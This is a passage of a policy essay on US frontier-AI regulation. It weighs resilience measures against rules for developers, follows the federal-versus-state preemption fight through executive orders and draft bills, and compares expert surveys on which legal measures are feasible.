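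The argument is a much weaker reason to avoid regulating developers. Resilience and regulation reduce different parts of the same risk. Suppose better disease control would prevent 30% of the deaths from any AI-assisted pandemic. Suppose also that frontier models are the source of half the danger and a law would cut that half by 50%, preventing 25% of the expected deaths. If the two work independently, together they prevent about 48%, since 0.70 × 0.75 leaves 52.5% of the deaths. Defenders also need developers to disclose what new models can do. If a software company learns in June that a new model can find a certain kind of flaw, it can fix its products before attackers get a similar model in September.

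Many defences also need legislation. A hospital pays the full cost of its backups, but patients elsewhere share the benefit when an attack fails to spread, so hospitals left to themselves will usually spend too little. Stockpiles and backup generators also can't help society recover from some outcomes, such as a virus that wipes out a population or a government that makes its rule permanent.

### Who decides, Washington or the states

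Americans who want legislation now may still disagree about whether Congress or the states should write it. A model released in California reaches every other state the same day, so one state's rules can in effect bind the whole country, including voters who had no say in them. Federal officials also have access to intelligence that states lack. But states have passed laws on frontier AI, and Congress has not. If states keep legislating, one legislature's mistake doesn't become the only rule.

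President Trump tried to settle the matter on December 11, 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some of the money in a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who leads the privacy group EPIC, replied that "the president does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". He is right that an order alone can't do this, though a federal statute or a valid agency regulation issued under one can. The task force still has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

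The administration has also tried other routes. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a proposed statement that a federal regulatory scheme overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act wherever they conflict with it. EPIC denies that the FTC has this power.

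A lawsuit can influence legislation even if no judge rules on it, as happened in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's AI Act. In May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. The suits may not have been the only cause, since legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025.

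In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how the models are used. The sponsors' reasons included the need for uniform rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become federal rules that state attorneys general could still enforce. But the federal government could have paused any state's lawsuit by filing its own, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

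The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Neither law has much to do with catastrophe. This gives some support to the worry that catastrophic risks distract from present harms, because Congress would have weakened rules on present harms as part of a deal on catastrophic risks.

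Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good. At the rate METR currently measures, time horizons would double ten times in three years, from 27 hours to more than 13 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but a law that stops states from responding in the meantime relies heavily on Congress to keep up.

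Later proposals have left the states more room. The FRONTIER Act of July would bar new state duties only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19 Trahan proposed changing this ban to "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws survive. The SAFE AI Act, which its sponsors outlined the same day, would also leave stronger state laws in place.

Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while one state allows 15 days and another only 24 hours. A federal ceiling would make the deadline 72 hours everywhere, whereas a federal floor would override the 15-day rule but leave the stricter 24-hour rule in force.

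Whole statutes are harder to compare than deadlines. A state might require reports within 24 hours but cover only fatal incidents, and it is unclear whether that is more protective than a 72-hour federal rule that covers every loss of control. Congress could avoid many disputes by telling courts to compare one duty at a time. A company would then follow the state deadline for deaths and the federal one for everything else. A federal floor would protect people better than the June draft, but it would give companies less of the uniformity they want.

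Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), which predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive but says a federal standard and tougher oversight are possible. Democratic control makes a broad ban on state AI laws less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a strong federal law. Trump can veto any bill, an override takes two-thirds of both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a federal law will probably need support from both parties.

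### What 24 experts expected in early 2025

In January and February 2025, RAND, a research institute, asked 24 American experts in AI technology and policy about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure over three rounds of questions (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*). The experts doubted whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more sceptical about feasibility than at the start. They answered before California passed SB 53 and well over a year before the Hugging Face breach, so the table compares their views with later events.

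| Measure | Experts' view in early 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives to find and disclose risks | One of the two most promising | California and the EU have made some disclosure compulsory; New York's duties begin in January |
| Voluntary safety standards | One of the two most promising | Companies have signed the EU's Code and a White House accord |
| Mandatory audits | Among the least promising | New York dropped its audit duty; the FRONTIER Act would require audits |
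| Mandatory safety standards | Among the least promising | The EU requires developers to reduce systemic risk; California lets them set their own standards |
| Government restrictions on developers and others | Among the least promising | Congress has passed none for frontier models, but the White House has influenced who gets new ones |
| Comprehensive federal law | Unlikely within five to ten years | Members of Congress have proposed several bills but passed none |

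The experts were largely right about politics. The states moved first, and New York dropped its audit requirement during negotiations. The experts' doubts about federal action are consistent with events so far, but less than two years of the five to ten years have passed, and bills that would require audits now have sponsors from both parties. The experts seem to have underestimated how soon the federal government might restrict access to models without a statute.

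The study is weaker evidence about which measures would make AI safer, because it collected 24 people's opinions about broad categories. Mandatory audits, for example, differ greatly depending on whether the developer or the government chooses the assessor. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest measures that need less political agreement, such as legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

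A larger survey points towards stricter law. In late 2025, researchers questioned 272 experts from many countries. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes on current trends. The survey counted financial losses and harm to privacy as well as deaths, so these figures can't be compared with estimates of extinction. The experts thought that voluntary action by developers needed to be backed by rules and enforcement. The two groups answered different questions, and an expert could consistently believe both that enforceable rules are necessary and that Congress is unlikely to pass them.
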